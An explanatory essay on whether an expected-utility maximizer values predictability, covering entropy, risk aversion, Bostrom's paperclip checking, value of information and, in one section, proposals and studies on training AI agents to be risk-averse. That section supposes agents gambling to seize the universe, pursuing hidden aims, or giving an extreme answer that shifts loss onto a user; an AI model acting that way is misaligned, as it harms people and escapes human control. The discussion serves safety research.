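# Whether an expected-utility maximizer prefers a predictable and controllable environment

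## The question and the ideas it needs

Organization theorists have long argued that large organizations try to reduce uncertainty, and that armed forces try harder than most. The best-known version of this argument is in the political scientist Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984). According to the summary in Miller's *Defense Policy and Doctrinal Insulation* (2005), militaries try so hard to reduce uncertainty that they come to prefer elaborate offensive doctrines. Attacking gives a military the initiative, because it acts first and shapes the situation its adversary has to respond to.

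But militaries have other reasons to favor the offensive. *Civil-Military Relations and Strategy* (Kimminau 2001) lists those that scholars give. An offensive strategy advances the organization's own interests, makes the nation more dependent on military expertise and more willing to pay for it, reduces uncertainty in planning, and exploits technological strengths. An agent with no budget to defend or officers to reassure would lack several of these motives. If it cared only about its mission and had no dislike of surprise, would it still seek the initiative, steadier results and control over the other actors around it?

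Anyone who has run an operation will be inclined to think that an expected-utility maximizer prefers a predictable environment, since plans tend to fail when something unexpected happens, while the standard theory of rational choice has no separate term for unpredictability. These views are compatible if the agent wants predictability only as a means. An agent with an instrumental preference wants a thing because it raises the expected value of something else. An agent with an intrinsic preference wants the thing for its own sake, even when it changes no outcome that matters to the mission. An agent with no intrinsic preference for predictability might still have an instrumental one, depending on its situation.

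### Expected utility

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose an act without knowing which outcome it will bring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces it with the example of a walker who has two possible acts, taking an umbrella and leaving it at home. Two states of the world, rain and no rain, are outside her control. Each combination of act and state produces one of three outcomes: she ends up dry but encumbered, wet, or dry and free.

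She then needs two sets of numbers. The probabilities measure how likely each outcome is if she performs a given act. The utilities measure how strongly she prefers each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with the probabilities as weights:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given act $A$, $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6, and the utilities are 5 for being encumbered, 0 for being wet and 10 for being dry and free. Taking the umbrella gives a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. An expected-utility maximizer picks the act with the highest expected utility, so the walker takes the umbrella.

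The utilities carry more information than an order of preference. If the walker's utilities change to 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free, their order stays the same, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she leaves it. Changing the gaps between outcomes changes how much she will give up to avoid the worst one. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, would not change her choice. The unit is arbitrary, so even tons of cargo can serve.

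The probabilities in the formula can be objective chances or an agent's degrees of belief. Degrees of belief are the natural reading when the subject is predictability, because the same event can be predictable to one actor but not to another. For example, a militia commander may have little doubt about where his men will be tonight, while the people in the convoy they are waiting for are much less certain.

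Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, applies expected utility theory to agents that face a sequence of choices, and points out that maximizing expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. An agent could therefore maximize expected utility and also dislike surprises, if it counted being surprised as part of an outcome and assigned such outcomes lower utility. This report considers a narrower case, a plain expected-utility maximizer whose utility depends on the mission objective, such as tons delivered or a position held, and contains no term for surprise.

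### Why entropy does not enter the sum

Information theorists measure the uncertainty in a set of probabilities by its entropy, which is zero when one result is certain and highest when all the possible results are equally likely. In bits, the entropy of the results of an act is

$$H(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{P_A(o)}$$

so that a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The formula looks a lot like the one for expected utility. Both are averages, and both use the same weights. In entropy, the quantity averaged is the logarithm of one over the probability, a measure of how surprising the outcome would be, and it depends on the probability alone. In expected utility it is $U(o)$, which a plain maximizer fixes before looking at any probabilities. A hundred tons delivered count as a hundred whether the delivery was a foregone conclusion or a fluke.

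In the walker's case, taking the umbrella has an entropy of zero because the outcome is certain, and leaving it has an entropy of 0.97 bits. These entropies are the same under both sets of utilities, but she takes the umbrella under the first set and leaves it under the second, so the entropies alone don't determine her choice.

Acts with equal expected utility make the point more directly. Take three ways of delivering 60 tons on average:

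- a certain 60 tons (zero bits);
- a fair coin flip between 100 tons and 20 (one bit);
- a draw from sixteen equally likely results, 45, 47, 49 and so on up to 75 (four bits).

If utility is tons delivered, all three have an expected utility of exactly 60, so the agent ranks them equally. The list also shows that entropy is different from variance, the spread of results around their mean. The draw has four times the entropy of the coin flip but a smaller variance, because its results are always within 15 tons of the mean and the coin flip's are always 40 tons away.

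When acts tie, the theory permits any of them, so an agent could always choose the more predictable one and still maximize expected utility. But it could not give up any expected utility for predictability. If the certain delivery fell from 60 tons to 59.9, the agent would choose the coin flip.

Other theories of choice let an agent care about risk itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it, along with infinite value, incommensurable goods and imprecise probabilities. An agent that followed a rival theory might prefer a guaranteed 59.9 tons to the coin flip, and so might one designed to avoid surprise. In both cases the preference would come from something added to the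 mission, and the question excludes such additions.

The argument shows only that the maximizer won't give up expected utility to get low entropy for its own sake. Low entropy might still tend to accompany something the mission rewards. The formula alone can't settle whether it does, so we need to examine a case with some structure.

### A convoy with three routes

An agent has to get supplies to a town, and its utility is the number of tons that arrive. It can send a convoy by the north road or the south road, and the convoy delivers 100 tons if the road is open and 20 if it is blocked. A militia blocks only the north road with probability 0.5, only the south road with probability 0.3, and both with probability 0.2. There is also a slow detour that the militia can't reach, which always delivers 50 tons. The agent must commit to a route before it learns which roads are blocked.

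| Route | Only north blocked (0.5) | Only south blocked (0.3) | Both blocked (0.2) | Expected tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North road | 20 | 100 | 20 | 44 |
| South road | 100 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Detour | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The south road is open only when the militia has gone to the north road alone, which has probability 0.5, so its expected delivery is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 tons. The north road is open with probability 0.3, so its expected delivery is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 tons. The agent therefore sends the convoy south, accepting an even chance of delivering only 20 tons when it could have delivered 50 for certain.

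The ranking does not follow the entropy of the tonnage. The south road, the least predictable act, comes first with an entropy of one bit. The detour, the most predictable, comes second with zero, and the north road comes last with 0.88 bits.

The example assumes that the militia's position does not depend on the route the agent picks, as it might if the militia had an informant at the depot. This avoids a long-running dispute over what "the probability of an outcome given an act" means. Evidential decision theorists use the ordinary conditional probability, treating the choice of an act as evidence about the world. Causal decision theorists who follow Leonard Savage's approach add up the probabilities of the states in which the act would produce the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the two definitions can disagree when someone has predicted the agent's choice and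 acted on the prediction. They agree when acts and states are independent and each combination of act and state determines the outcome, as in the table.

### Three things that can be predictable

Predictability is how concentrated the agent's probabilities are, given an act. The definition must also specify what those probabilities are about, and the convoy example has three candidates.

They may be about whole histories, meaning everything that happens from departure to arrival, including which truck leads, where it rains and who takes a wrong turn. If the dispatcher draws the order of six trucks from a hat, there are 720 possible orders, so the draw adds about 9.5 bits of entropy to the history of the trip. The draw doesn't change the tonnage, so the agent has no reason to care about it. The same holds for longer plans. In the framework that Tarsney uses, a strategy is a full set of instructions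 for a tree of choices and chance events, and the agent compares strategies only by the probabilities they give to final outcomes. If those outcomes are tonnages, two strategies with the same probabilities over tonnages are equally good, however eventful the trips are.

The probabilities may instead be about the mission's result, measured in tonnage. The detour makes the tonnage perfectly predictable because it avoids the militia, which remains as hard to predict as before. Whether the agent values a more predictable result depends on how utility varies with the result. For the convoy, each additional ton adds the same utility, so the agent considers only the average tonnage and ignores the spread.

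They may instead be about a variable the agent must respond to because its value determines which act is best. The militia's position is such a variable. The best route is the south road if the militia blocks only the north, the north road if it blocks only the south, and the detour if it blocks both. The best route does not depend on the weather at sea, however uncertain that weather is. The agent has 1.49 bits of uncertainty about the militia's position, and this is probably what a commander means when he complains that the enemy is unpredictable.

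One of these can easily occur without the others, and someone arguing for predictability can switch between them without noticing. "The enemy will be easier to predict" is a claim about a variable the agent responds to, while "the operation will have a steadier result" is about the mission. Inferring the second from the first requires a further premise about what the agent will do with its better predictions, and inferring "the operation will deliver more" from either requires another.

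Predictability of the militia is the most promising of the three candidates, so it makes a fair test. Suppose the militia were certain to block both roads. The entropy of its position would fall from 1.49 bits to zero. The agent would take the detour, and the tonnage would also be certain. If the weather and the trucks were unchanged, the history of the trip would be easier to foresee too. The world would be more predictable in all three senses, but it would be worth 50 tons to the agent, 10 fewer than the original uncertain world. If the militia were instead certain to block only one road, whether north or south, the entropy would again be zero, but the convoy would take the other road and deliver 100 tons.

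The same is true of near-certainty. Suppose the militia blocks only the north road with probability 0.9 and both roads with probability 0.1. The south road is then worth 92 tons. If the probabilities are swapped, the south road is worth only 28 tons, so the agent takes the detour, which is worth 50. The entropy of the militia's position is 0.47 bits in both cases, because entropy doesn't depend on which event has which probability, but the agent does better when the likely event is the one that leaves the south road open.

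A militia that always blocks both roads is more predictable, but it is also a stronger opponent, and the lost tons are due to its strength. Even so, the comparison shows that predictability by itself did not make up for the loss. A cleaner test would keep the odds at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and tell the agent before departure which roads are blocked, so that only the agent's knowledge changes. Forcing the militia off a road is a different kind of change, because it alters what the militia does.

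## Variance and the shape of the objective

The agent in the convoy example sends its trucks down the south road because each ton that arrives adds as much utility as the one before it. In many supply missions, the value of a ton depends on how much has already arrived. In a town short of food, the first 20 tons may keep people alive and the last 20 may sit in a warehouse until spring. An agent whose utility reflects this will care about the spread of the tonnage as well as its average, even though its utility contains no term for surprise.

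### Risk attitude

Economists isolate the effect of spread by changing it while keeping the mean fixed. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz gave the standard definition of such a change in 1970. Adding a gamble with an average of zero to each outcome of an existing gamble produces a mean-preserving spread of the original. For example, the south road's even chance of 100 tons or 20 is a mean-preserving spread of a certain 60 tons, because it adds or removes 40 tons with equal probability.

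How an agent ranks the two depends on the curvature of its utility. Utility is concave if each additional ton adds less than the last. Jensen's inequality then holds for any uncertain tonnage $X$:

$$E[U(X)] \le U(E[X])$$

An agent with concave utility values a gamble at most as much as receiving its average for certain. Going from 60 tons up to 100 adds less utility than going from 60 down to 20 takes away, so an even chance of 100 or 20 leaves the agent worse off than a certain 60. Such an agent is risk-averse. If utility is linear, the agent values the gamble and its average equally and is risk-neutral. If utility is convex, so that each ton adds more than the last, the agent prefers the gamble and is risk-seeking. The same reasoning applies to each result of a larger gamble, so an agent with concave utility never prefers a mean-preserving spread to the original.

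The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. The south road's certainty equivalent depends on the agent's utility function.

| Utility of $x$ tons | Certainty equivalent of the south road | Best route |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 60 tons | South road |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 52.4 tons | South road |
| $\ln x$ | 44.7 tons | Detour |

With square-root utility, an even chance of 100 or 20 tons has an expected utility of 7.24, the same as a certain 52.4 tons. With logarithmic utility, it is equivalent to a certain 44.7 tons, the geometric mean of 100 and 20. The detour delivers a certain 50 tons, so the logarithmic agent takes it and the square-root agent does not. Both agents are risk-averse and would accept a lower average for a steadier result, but the detour lowers the average by 10 tons, and the square-root agent would give up only 7.6.

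The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt measured the strength of risk aversion by

$$r(x) = -\frac{U''(x)}{U'(x)}$$

where $U'$ is the utility of an additional ton and $U''$ is the rate at which that utility changes. Dividing by $U'$ removes the arbitrary unit of utility. For a small gamble with variance $\sigma^2$, the agent will give up about $\tfrac{1}{2}\,r\,\sigma^2$ of the mean to be rid of the risk. The measure is $1/(2x)$ for square-root utility and $1/x$ for logarithmic utility, so the logarithmic agent is twice as risk-averse at every tonnage. The south road has a variance of 1,600, which gives estimates of 6.7 and 13.3 tons. The exact figures are 7.6 and 15.3, because the gamble is not small. If $x\,r(x)$ is constant, as it is for both functions (0.5 and 1), the agent switches to the detour at a value of about 0.65.

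Variance, the only measure of spread in the approximation, is not enough to determine how a risk-averse agent ranks gambles with the same mean. Consider another road that delivers 66.6 tons nine times in ten and only 0.6 tons the rest of the time. Its mean is also 60, and its variance is 392, about a quarter of the south road's. The square-root agent values it at 55.1 tons and prefers it to the south road. The logarithmic agent values it at 41.6 tons and prefers the south road, because logarithmic utility falls very steeply near zero. Risk-averse agents can disagree about these gambles because neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other. "Less variance is better" is a safe rule for all risk-averse agents only when the change removes a mean-preserving spread.

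### Missions that succeed or fail

An objective such as holding a bridge is either achieved or not. If success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, the expected utility of an act is its probability of success. The convoy's mission is also of this kind if the town needs a minimum tonnage to get through the winter and has no use for more.

Suppose the minimum is 50 tons. The detour is certain to succeed, the south road succeeds with probability 0.5 and the north road with probability 0.3, so the agent takes the detour. If the minimum is 80 tons, the detour always fails and the south road still succeeds half the time, so the agent takes the south road. It would do so even if the detour delivered 79 tons, 19 more than the south road's average.

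The same reversal occurs when results vary continuously. The table gives the probability of success when the tonnage roughly follows a bell curve with a mean of 60.

| Standard deviation | Minimum of 50 tons | Minimum of 80 tons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| 20 tons | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 40 tons | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The agent reduces the spread of outcomes when the average is well above the threshold, because spread can then only add failures. When the average is below the threshold, success requires an unusual result, so the agent increases the spread and will even accept a lower average to do so. For example, with a minimum of 80 tons, a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 40 give a success probability of 0.23, compared with 0.16 for a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. A commander in this position has a reason to prefer a confused battle to an orderly one, even without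 any taste for risk.

### Making sure of a limited goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a success-or-failure goal can lead to unlimited effort, even though nothing beyond success counts. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, uses the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, the agent can't be completely certain that it counted correctly. More counting, better sensors and more computers would reduce the remaining doubt. Stopping would achieve nothing that the goal rewards, so the agent keeps checking and building infrastructure to check with.

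Checking raises the agent's expected probability of success only if the agent can fix what it finds. Otherwise, the chance of bad news balances the chance of reassurance. Suppose the convoy agent is 99% sure that the town has its 50 tons, and each round of checking and making up shortfalls halves the remaining chance of failure. Successive rounds add 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and so on to the probability of success. The gains soon become tiny but never reach zero, so an agent with no other use for its trucks has no reason to stop.

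The agent would eventually stop if each round carried a penalty. With a penalty of 0.001 in utility per round, it would stop after three rounds, because a fourth would add only 0.000625 before the penalty. The penalty can be an explicit term in the goal, and Bostrom makes an exception for goals that penalize strategies with very wide-ranging impacts. It can also come from competing goals. For example, a quartermaster responsible for ten towns has to take the trucks for a fourth check from a town that has received nothing.

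Checking may be dangerous even for an agent with a single goal. If opening the warehouse creates a 0.001 probability of theft, the fourth round of checking does more harm than good. Taking over the whole district to guard one delivery might provoke resistance that is far more likely than a miscount to ruin the mission, at least while others can still resist the agent. But these risks limit the agent's methods more than its motive to check. It would resume checking if it found a safe way that used few resources.

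Satiation in quantity does not prevent the problem, since the paperclip goal already has it: an eleventh paperclip adds nothing. Satiation in probability would prevent it, through a rule such as "stop once success is 99% likely." But expected utility increases linearly with the probability of success, so a plain maximizer has no such stopping point, and an agent that followed the rule would be using a different theory of choice. A deadline is more useful because nothing the agent does after Friday can affect whether the supplies arrived by Friday, though the agent is still free to use everything it has before then.

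Bostrom's agent ends up with a very predictable mission result because its probability of success is close to one. But raising the probability of success can also make the result harder to predict. When the town needs 80 tons, moving from the detour to the south road raises that probability from 0 to 0.5 and the entropy of the result from 0 to 1 bit.

### When the situation creates the curvature

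Curvature can come from an agent's situation as well as from its goal, so an agent with a linear goal may look risk-averse about its resources. Suppose the agent's utility is the total number of tons delivered, and it assigns its trucks, each to one trip, among trips of different lengths. The best trip delivers 20 tons, and the next three deliver 15, 10 and 5. Four trucks are therefore worth 50 tons, and two are worth 35. A coin flip between four trucks and none has an expected value of 25 tons, so the agent would rather have two trucks for certain, even though it is risk-neutral about tons.

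The risk of ruin has a similar effect over time. Suppose that in one of every ten blockages on the south road, the militia also keeps the trucks, which the agent cannot replace. Each trip down that road then carries a 5% chance of ending all later deliveries. The agent runs one convoy a week and wants to maximize total tonnage. In the final week it takes the south road, which delivers 10 more tons on average than the detour. In earlier weeks, taking the south road also reduces expected later deliveries by 5%, so the agent prefers the detour when those deliveries exceed 200 tons. Working backward from the final week gives expected totals of 60, 117, 171 and 223 tons with one, two, three and four weeks left. The agent therefore takes the detour when five or more weeks remain and the south road for the last four.

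The agent's goal is linear throughout. It is cautious early on to protect its trucks, which become less valuable as the mission runs out. Someone who saw only the weekly deliveries might conclude instead that the agent disliked risk and that its attitude changed near the end.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) analyzed a general version of this problem in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. Their agent maximizes the sum of its rewards over a fixed period, but each reward also changes its budget, and the process ends if the budget hits zero. They proved that an agent with a large enough budget takes the action with the highest expected reward. With a small budget and a long time left, it can favor the action with the best chance of survival. With a small budget and little time left, it can become risk-seeking, because it cannot lose more than it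 has.

They illustrate the last case with an AI assistant that keeps a running score of a user's satisfaction. A moderate answer gains 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. An extreme answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. If the current score is 10 and one round remains, the assistant can lose only 10 points in either case. Its average gain is then 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extreme one, so it gives the extreme answer. The user still bears the possible loss of 100 points. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that their labels describe patterns of choice and don't exactly match economists' definition, which is based on curvature. Even so, the example shows that the threat of ruin does not always make an agent more cautious.

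### Steering against noise

Some missions consist of keeping a variable close to a target, and engineers usually give such missions a quadratic cost. Imagine an aircraft that is $x$ kilometers off its planned track. In each period the agent makes a correction $u$, and then a gust of wind adds a random displacement $w$ with a mean of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$$

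The cost in each period is $x^2 + u^2$, so large errors and large corrections are both expensive. Suppose the future cost of being at $x$ is $Px^2$ plus a constant, for some number $P$ still to find. The agent then chooses $u$ to minimize

$$x^2 + u^2 + P\,(x+u)^2 + P\sigma^2$$

The wind appears only in the last term, which the agent's choice does not affect. The best correction is $u = -\frac{P}{1+P}\,x$. For $P to be the same in every period, it must satisfy $P^2 = P + 1$, which gives $P = 1.618$. The agent should therefore correct 61.8% of its current error in each period, whether the air is calm or stormy. Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) showed more generally that in problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and additive noise, the agent can replace each uncertain disturbance with its average and act as if that average were certain. This result is called certainty equivalence,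 and it is unrelated to the certainty equivalent of a gamble.

Such an agent strongly prefers to fly in calmer air, although an observer couldn't tell this from its steering corrections alone, because noise doesn't affect how it steers. Its average loss per period is $1.618\,\sigma^2$, or 14.6 if the gusts have a standard deviation of 3 kilometers. Halving the standard deviation would reduce the loss to 3.6, so the agent would accept up to 10.9 in additional loss per period to reach calmer air, for instance by flying at another altitude. The reason is again Jensen's inequality, since a quadratic loss makes utility concave in the error.

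The steering rule does change if the agent is uncertain about the effect of its own actions. The economist William Brainard analyzed this case in 1967, with government policy in mind. Suppose the aircraft is 10 kilometers off track and only the squared error after one correction matters. A correction of $u$ moves the aircraft by $au$, where $a$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected squared error is

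$$(u-10)^2 + 0.25\,u^2$$

A full correction of 10 gives an expected squared error of 25, while the best choice, 8, gives 20. Correcting by less leaves some error on average but reduces the variance that the agent creates by acting. The agent would accept a loss of up to 20 elsewhere to learn to make its corrections work exactly as intended. The advice to correct by less depends on the uncertainty about $a$ being independent of the other disturbances. If the aircraft responds more strongly when the wind is pushing it further from the track, the best correction is larger.

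### Uncertain dates

Concave utility in tons and quadratic costs might suggest that sensible goals usually reward steadiness. A common way of valuing time has the opposite effect. Suppose a delivery at date $t$ is worth $0.9^t$, so that each period of delay takes off 10% of the remaining value. A certain delivery at date 5 is worth 0.590. If the delivery instead comes at date 1 or date 9 with equal chance, the average date is still 5, and the value is

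$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9^1 + 0.9^9) = 0.644$$

The agent prefers the uncertain date because $0.9^t$ is convex in $t$. Each 10% loss applies to a smaller amount than the one before, so moving the delivery four periods earlier adds more value than moving it four periods later removes. The agent would accept a guaranteed date only if it came before about date 4.2. It would have this preference even if it couldn't adapt to the date once it became known, though the ability to adapt can be a separate source of gains from volatility.

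People do not seem to choose this way. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* that expected discounted utility requires people to be risk-seeking over lotteries in which the prize is fixed and only the date is random. In an experiment with real payments, almost all of their subjects violated this requirement. Many people would therefore share a planner's feeling that a reliable delivery date must be better than an unreliable one. The feeling may reflect something that the discounting formula leaves out, such as a deadline for the supplies. If the town runs out of food at date 6, the certain delivery always arrives in time and the uncertain one does so half the time.

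### Risk aversion in AI agents

The answer for an artificial agent depends on the same details. Researchers have recently started to ask which risk attitudes AI systems have and which ones developers could give them. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI agents to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. Their starting example is an agent that wants to maximize the expected number of paperclips and can turn each unit of resources into one more paperclip. If it understands this and acts on it, it will be risk-neutral in resources. With a 50% chance of seizing the universe, it would agree not to try only if offered at least half the universe.

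Thornley and MacAskill recommend a utility function of the form $1 - e^{-\alpha w}$, where $w$ is the agent's wealth and $\alpha$ is its Arrow-Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion. Because $\alpha$ is the same at every level of wealth, the agent does not become more willing to gamble as it gets richer. With $\alpha = 0.01$ per dollar, it is indifferent between about $38 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. It would also choose a 51% chance of about $394 over a 50% chance of taking over everything, because its utility can never exceed 1 and is already about 0.98 at $394. With $\alpha$ 10,000 times smaller, the agent is nearly risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000 but still extremely cautious about large ones, and would cooperate for a 51% chance of about $3.94 million rather than accept a 50% chance of taking over everything.

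Current language models seem risk-averse when asked to choose investments. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models menus of assets that differed in expected return and standard deviation. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees. Their rankings were fairly stable, but moving an option to another position in the menu, or adding a third asset that was plainly worse than one already there, could change how strongly a model favored an option. The models also had to answer immediately with a single letter, so the result is weak evidence about what an agent would do after working through a long plan. It may reflect the investment advice in their training data more than any objective they pursue.

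Training can change a model's risk attitudes. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a model to match attitudes they had set in advance. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, found that further training could move models toward a chosen utility function, but instructions and examples in the prompt could not.

Ensuring that the attitude holds when the stakes rise is harder. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and then offered it choices with astronomically large prizes. Training raised the rate at which it chose the safe option from about 2% to around 70% with the two best methods, 52% with a third and 39% with a fourth. This is a large change, but a model that still gambles in nearly a third of cases is a poor safeguard against a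 catastrophe, and Zhang and colleagues say that it is not yet reliable.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instill risk aversion as part of a model's character. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent and trained four models to behave as if the description were always in their prompt. All four readily followed the description when it actually was in the prompt, in contrast to what Wang and colleagues had found. On questions in the standard format, the training worked much better on the two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models. When the format changed, however, the best-trained Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. The training also made all four models prefer short-term rewards more strongly, and it made the largest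 one too cautious on every gamble close to its point of indifference.

Commenters on *Risk-Averse AIs* have raised other doubts about the proposal. One worries that an AI with hidden aims might become cautious about everything, including deals with humans, in which case its risk aversion would not make it easier to bargain with. Another, on the Effective Altruism Forum, would be surprised if current techniques could make risk aversion carry over to a superintelligent system. One of the proposal's two authors replied that he was also unsure.

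The proposal concerns the agent's own resources, and an agent can be risk-averse about its own money but risk-neutral about the quantity its mission is to increase. Forethought compares it to a hedge fund trader who may be cautious with personal savings but whose bonus rewards taking well-priced risks with the fund's money. Training an agent to be risk-averse about its own money may also make it risk-averse about its mission. In the Gemma models that Dhoot and colleagues trained, risk aversion about money carried over strongly to computing time and more weakly to lives saved and to money for a user. An agent that applied the same utility function to lives as to its dollars would choose to save 40 people for certain over an even chance of saving 100.

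## Knowing before acting: the value of information

The risk-neutral convoy agent would not give up any tons on average to make its deliveries steadier. It would give up quite a lot to find out which roads the militia has blocked before the trucks leave. Suppose a scout can look at both roads and report without error. The convoy then delivers 100 tons whenever a road is open, and 50 by the detour when both are blocked. The agent doesn't know in advance which report it will get, so it weights the result of each possible report by its probability:

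$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 50 = 90$$

Without the scout, the best it can do is 60 tons. The scout is therefore worth up to 30 tons per trip.

The engineer Ronald Howard worked out this way of pricing knowledge in "Information Value Theory", a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. The value of information is the difference between two maximized expected utilities, one for an agent that chooses after learning something and one for an agent that chooses before:

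$$VOI = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_A EU(A \mid e) \;-\; \max_A EU(A)$$

Here $e$ is a possible report and $EU(A \mid e)$ is the expected utility of act $A$ once the agent has heard it. Howard imagined buying the report from a clairvoyant who is never wrong. No real investigation of the same question could be worth more than the most the agent would pay the clairvoyant, so nobody should spend more than 30 tons per trip on finding the militia.

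Risk attitude is a separate matter, but it affects how much an agent would give up for the scout. An agent with square-root utility would give up at most 34.8 tons, and a more risk-averse agent with logarithmic utility at most 33.8. For the logarithmic agent, knowing more about the militia makes the tonnage it will deliver harder to predict but still leaves it better off. Without the scout, it would take the detour and deliver exactly 50 tons, and with the scout it delivers either 100 or 50.

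### What makes an answer valuable

Howard begins his paper by arguing that attempts to use Claude Shannon's information theory outside communications had mostly failed because a theory based only on probabilities cannot describe how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision.

His example is a company bidding for a contract. Its cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, and the two are independent. With no further information, the company should bid 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost in advance would add 1/96. Learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling the expected profit. The rival bid has only one bit more entropy than the cost, but learning it is worth 27 times as much because the company can do more with that information. It can bid just under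 the rival when that price would cover its expected cost, and otherwise stay out.

Learning both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values. In the convoy example, learning both is worth less than the sum. If a scout looks only at the north road, the convoy uses it when it is open and otherwise goes south. The convoy delivers 100 tons unless the militia is on both roads, in which case it delivers 20, for an average of 84. Looking only at the south road also brings the average to 84. Each report alone is worth 24 tons, but the two together are worth only 30, because the second report matters only when the militia might be on both roads.

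### Why free information cannot hurt a lone agent

The value of information is never negative if the information is free and the agent has nobody else to worry about. An agent that ignores the report has to settle on one act for every report it might have heard. Its best expected utility is

$$\max_A \sum_e P(e)\,EU(A \mid e)$$

An agent that listens can pick a different act for each report, which gives

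$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_A EU(A \mid e)$$

For each report, the best act is at least as good as the single act the first agent chose. Every term in the second sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term in the first, so the second sum is at least as large as the first. The gain is zero if the same act is best, or tied for best, after every possible report, and positive otherwise.

The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in 1967, and Skyrms analyzes it in *The Value of Knowledge*. Graves (1989) notes in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that Leonard Savage had already shown in 1954 that free information never has negative expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a 1931 article by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s, in a note that wasn't published until 1990.

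Ramsey drew his version of the argument as a graph. Each act's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the agent's probabilities, and the value of the best act follows the upper edge of those lines, which is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the agent therefore never loses on average from anything that changes its probabilities, as long as the changes average out to zero. It gains on average if no single act is best after every possible change. So an agent that is neutral about the spread of its tonnage can still gain from a spread in its own beliefs. Skyrms shows that the argument only requires the agent to expect that its future probabilities will, on average, equal its present ones. The agent doesn't have to learn any fact for certain.

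The proof depends on some assumptions, which Skyrms lists. Observing something must not change it. He gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, but has already lit it to make sure. The agent must also be confident that it will revise its beliefs properly and then choose the best act.

Scouting can easily break the first assumption. Suppose that if the militia spots the scout, it blocks both roads before the convoy leaves. The scout reports this, and the agent takes the detour. If the probability of being spotted is $s$, the expected delivery is $90(1-s) + 50s$, which is above 60 tons only when $s$ is below 0.75. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim. Wheeler argues that supposed exceptions of this kind hide a cost of learning, which the agent should count like any other.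 The two differ less than they seem to, since both would have the agent count the risk of alerting the militia before sending a scout.

Another exception, which is harder to describe as a cost, arises for evidential decision theorists, who treat their own choice as evidence about the world. Good's proof uses Savage's version of decision theory, and Skyrms shows that the result fails for evidential theorists. Suppose a predictor who is right 60% of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to also take an open box containing $1,000. An evidential agent values taking one box at $600,000 and taking both at $401,000, so it takes one. If it looked inside the closed box first, it would take both whatever it saw, because its choice would no longer be evidence about the contents and theesecond box would add $1,000.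 The agent therefore expects to lose $199,000 by looking, and would refuse to look even for free. The convoy agent does not face this problem, because the militia's position is independent of its choice. An agent in a game can also lose by being informed, if the other players know that it is and change their behavior.

### Answers that are worth nothing

The cases where information has no value matter most for the question of predictability. A forecast of the weather at sea is worthless to the convoy, but even a report that makes the militia easier to predict can be worthless.

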